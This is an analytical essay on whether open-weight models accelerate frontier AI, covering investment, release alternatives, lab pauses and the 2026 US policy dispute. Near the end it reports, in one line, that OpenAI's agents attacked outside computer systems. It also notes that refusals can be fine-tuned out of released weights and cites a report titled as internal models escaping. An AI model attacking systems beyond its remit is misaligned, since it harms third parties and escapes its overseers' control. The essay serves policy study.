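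Suppose a closed model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. The company breaks even if that takes four months, but loses $500 million if it takes three, and investors may then decline to fund a successor. However, the company would also have a reason to spend more if doing so extended its lead. Which effect is stronger depends on how much each extra month of lead costs, which can't be determined from this argument alone.

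Lambert welcomes the slowdown because it gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. He also expects open models to help AI spread faster by making it cheaper and letting businesses adapt it to their own work, though he thinks such adoption takes a long time. Ball and Lambert largely agree about the effect on investment but disagree about whether to welcome it.

Bostrom had described this trade-off ten years earlier, drawing on the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Free sharing spreads an idea, but a company that cannot stop others from using its idea has less reason to pay for the research that produces it. Monopoly profits are wasteful in the short run but may fund the next round of innovation. Bostrom also cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, a single philanthropic developer can slow growth by driving out more commercial research than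 it contributes. Open-weight models could plausibly have this effect because they compete directly with products that fund frontier research.

Bostrom thought some incentives would remain under openness. Copying takes time, so the originator of an idea may be the only one able to use it for a while, as closed developers are during the lag. A company can also profit if the idea makes something it owns more valuable. In his example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore benefits from its own deposits even if every competitor copies the technique. Openness also helps with recruitment, since talented researchers like to work where they can publish.

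Stout makes a similar reply to Ball using Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Linux did not end investment in software. It became the basis of Android and much of the cloud-computing business, and companies made money from the products and services around it. Stout also argues against Ball that if customers will pay for the best model, free ones that trail it are little threat, and if they switch, the best model was not worth its price to them.

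Customers may want the best model and still refuse to pay enough to cover its development once a good free one exists, which weakens the second point. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because profits from cloud computing or phones pay for frontier training only if the companies that earn them also train frontier models. Google does, but OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models. Moonshot's experience supports Stout better. After it published K3's performance and promised to release the weights, so many people signed up for its paid service that it had to pause new subscriptions.

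### Investment in 2026

Investors have sometimes reacted as Ball would predict. Stock markets fell in January 2025 as R1 became popular, and WVU's *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a university newsletter, links a fall in technology shares in mid-2026 to cheap Chinese open-weight models. The January 2025 fall is hard to interpret because, as The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* explains, R1 seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power. Investors who sold for that reason were worried about demand for chips rather than competition from a free product.

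The largest technology companies kept increasing their spending on data centres in 2026, even though open models had become strong competitors. Mozilla found that open models were eight of the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, though it handles only part of the market. Yet the WVU newsletter reports that Anthropic was rationing access to Claude that summer because it had run out of computing power, so cheap open models had not left it short of customers.

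Spending has grown, so good open models have not stopped investment. Ball's claim could still be true, because spending might have grown even faster without them. The growth also does not show that competition from open models caused the increase, since the companies expected more demand for AI generally. Much of the money pays for running models rather than training them, and a cloud company earns rent from its chips whether a customer runs an open model or a closed one. Open models could therefore increase spending on data centres while leaving OpenAI and Anthropic with less to spend on research. A better test would track what the frontier developers spend on training, but it would still need an estimate of what they would have spent without strong open models.

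## What the argument implies for policy

Most of the case for restricting open weights does not depend on whether they speed up AI progress. Seger and colleagues expected outsiders to add little at the frontier, but still thought developers should hold back some future models because they feared people would use them to build weapons or attack infrastructure. A government could doubt that open weights speed up progress and still restrict a release to prevent such misuse.

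### Grounds other than speed

A closed developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and fix a flaw for every user at once. Someone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and the developer won't know. Seger and colleagues also saw a problem with updates. People install ordinary software patches to protect themselves, but a safety patch for a model often removes a capability, so those who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the old version.

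Nobody can recall released weights, so any mistake is more serious, which is a reason to test a model before releasing it. Developers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, but they have no comparable test for whether thousands of strangers will find a method that the leading companies lack. A rule that makes release depend on test results can therefore deal with misuse much better than with acceleration.

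The acceleration argument matters in practice mainly for models that would pass such tests. Someone who wants to stop the release of a very capable but otherwise harmless model needs an argument like this one. They should probably want to restrict research papers too, since DeepSeek's paper on R1 was more useful to other developers than the weights were.

### Alternatives to full release

Seger and colleagues described several ways to share a model without simply publishing it. They wanted to reduce misuse while keeping the benefits of openness, among which they counted faster progress. These alternatives would prevent quite different amounts of outside experimentation.

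In a staged release, the developer puts successively larger versions of a model behind an API and watches how people use each one. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, it should be wary of publishing the weights, because users could remove the safeguards. If all goes well, it can publish them at the end. Staged release therefore only delays any acceleration that the weights would bring. A three-month process would delay experiments that need the weights by three months, while other experiments could start immediately. Seger and colleagues warned that the developer could lose customers to competitors in the meantime, unless regulation required the whole industry to follow the same process.

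Gated download means giving the weights to approved people, who run the model on their own machines. Developers would check recipients' identities and, where possible, mark each copy with a unique fingerprint. Recipients could do everything that open weights allow, so the loss depends on whom the developer turns away. A developer that approved university researchers would probably have let in the Alpaca team but not the hobbyists who extended LLaMA's context window. Weights can also leak despite these controls, as LLaMA's did.

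A research API keeps the weights on the developer's servers but gives approved researchers more control than ordinary customers, such as greater freedom to fine-tune. The developer still decides which experiments are possible, and it may restrict the training data or hide how it made the model. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who gave up comparing two groups of OpenAI models because they could not tell whether the groups differed in only one training step. Budget forcing would work only if the API allowed it, and researchers could not shrink the model to run on a laptop.

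None of this suits someone who wants slower progress. Seger and colleagues even suggested advancing capabilities by giving trusted collaborators the weights. That would exclude hobbyists, who mostly build applications, but still give access to the experts most likely to make discoveries that matter at the frontier.

### Whether a leader can pause

Bostrom worried about close competition because some safety work might depend on the details of a nearly finished system. A developer could then do that work only at the end, when it would lose the most by pausing. With many developers close behind, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. Close competition also discourages safeguards that make a system less useful. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer far in front could accept that for a while, but one with a narrow lead could not.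 Bostrom saw one possible advantage in a close race, since a single developer would be less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

How much open weights add to this problem depends on who the leading company's nearest rival is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The nearest rival to OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore usually another American company with a closed model, and deleting every open model would not change that. Open weights would matter more if the American companies agreed to slow down together, because their nearest rivals would then be Chinese companies, several of which publish their models. Even then, a company with enough chips to train the next model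 would still be a rival if it had kept its last one closed.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" through an international effort (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This is difficult because every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on while the others stop. Axios (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

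Anthropic then slowed one part of its work on its own. Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its designers intend) and the security of its weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The delay shows that a company in a close race can hold back a training run. But it does little to answer Bostrom, because six weeks is shorter than the few months' lead Amodei described and much shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example.

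Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate doesn't show how much open models undermine a pause, because measuring that would require comparing the same pause with and without open models.

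Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. That delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Likewise, if Moonshot withheld its next model, outside researchers could keep experimenting on the one they had already downloaded.

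A long pause by the leading companies would strengthen the acceleration argument. At present, those companies may soon discover for themselves much of what outsiders find. If they paused, outsiders' work would no longer duplicate theirs, and people could keep improving the weights they already had. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Outside improvements could add up over those years, although nobody could use them in a larger training run if the agreement prohibited one.

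There is also a case that the United States could afford to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Suppose two such companies are level and the American one stops for six months. It falls six months behind, measured by the Chinese company's pace, and then gains 0.9 months on its rival every month:

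6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 6.7 months to draw level

Publishing weights would give away some of the American company's research lead, but not its chips. Keeping the chips would help little if the first company to reach some level of AI gains a permanent advantage, since the Chinese company would be ahead for about a year in total.

### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made open weights a political question in the United States. The Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Some officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models.

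The industry replied on 24 July with a joint statement, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by early August. The signatories accepted that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They called distillation a legitimate technique, while agreeing that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models.

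The signatories also asked for public policy to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and training tools. This request should matter more to anyone worried about acceleration than the release of weights. If outsiders rarely advance the frontier because they lack computers and data, supplying both would remove much of the obstacle.

Many of the signatories would profit from cheap, widely available models. Nvidia and AMD sell chips whichever model a customer runs, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers, and Uber and Spotify are potential customers for cheaper AI. OpenAI and Google have more to lose because they sell access to closed models. Both abstained at first but later signed.

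Anthropic did not sign. In its statement of 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He was most worried about an authoritarian government building stronger models than the United States has. That danger does not depend on who publishes weights, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. His second worry was misuse. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

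Amodei wanted to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He also disputed the industry's claim about defenders, arguing that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas a defence could take years. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* makes the same argument, using the time it takes to develop a vaccine.

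Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Two of the measures he does support, on chips and distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That is a reason to judge them by evidence from people who don't sell closed models, though it doesn't make them bad policy.

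Neither side based its case on open weights shortening timelines. The signatories of the industry letter welcomed faster innovation, and Amodei wrote about dangerous abilities and the contest with China. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems. OpenAI signed the industry letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, naming the open-source community as a partner in developing ways to slow down (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Supporting both letters is consistent if open weights have little effect on how fast frontier AI advances.

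### Restriction by one country

People who cannot download a model from one country can often get a better one from another. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open model was almost three months closer to the frontier than the best American one. If the US government had stopped American companies from publishing weights, outsiders could have run most of the same experiments on Kimi, a Chinese open model. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to keep publishing. They have far fewer chips for serving customers than American companies do, and people who download a model run it on their own hardware.

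A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would prevent some experiments, though only by those businesses. It could even speed up progress at the frontier. Some of the businesses would switch to closed American models, and if Ball is right that open models take away revenue that pays for frontier research, the ban would restore some of that revenue.

A single country has more influence when its own developers hold models stronger than anything available for download. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best model, open models would immediately catch up with the public frontier, and American law could prevent that. The United States could also restrict Chinese developers' access to American models and chips. If those developers keep up mainly by distilling American models, stopping them would hold back open models everywhere without any rule about release. But the effect of a crackdown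 is hard to predict because, as the previous section explained, the extent to which Chinese companies rely on distillation is disputed. Chip controls could also hold back open models by making new ones harder to train. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills on chips that Amodei supports.

Safety tests have the same problem as bans, because one government's tests cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model that fails them. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thought limited cooperation might be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. In a first step toward cooperation,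 the White House was moving by November to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### If open models slow the frontier

If Ball and Lambert are right that free models discourage investment in better ones, someone who wants slower progress should favour releasing models. Lambert's Interconnects signed the industry letter alongside companies that praised open models for spurring innovation. So people can support the same policy while expecting it to have opposite effects on frontier progress.

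The case for slowing progress this way is stronger for some models than for others. A free model that does office work well takes revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that is unusually good at virology would take much less, and could help someone start an epidemic. Someone who wants to slow progress should therefore want open models that attract ordinary customers but show no dangerous abilities in tests. Developers may find this hard, because the programming skill businesses pay for is also useful for hacking. Amodei mentions research on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer.

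Slower progress would not necessarily make it easier to pause. Free models could reduce investment while also bringing more developers close to the leader. Advanced AI would then arrive later, but any developer who paused to make it safe would risk being overtaken. Someone who shares Bostrom's priorities might oppose release for that reason, even if they agree that it slows progress at the frontier.

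Government spending could also cancel the delay. If public money paid for the computing power the industry letter requested, developers would depend less on the profits that open models take away. By contrast, once a model with dangerous abilities is public, those abilities are permanently available. An uncertain delay is a poor reason to publish such a model, though it could justify publishing one that has passed its tests.
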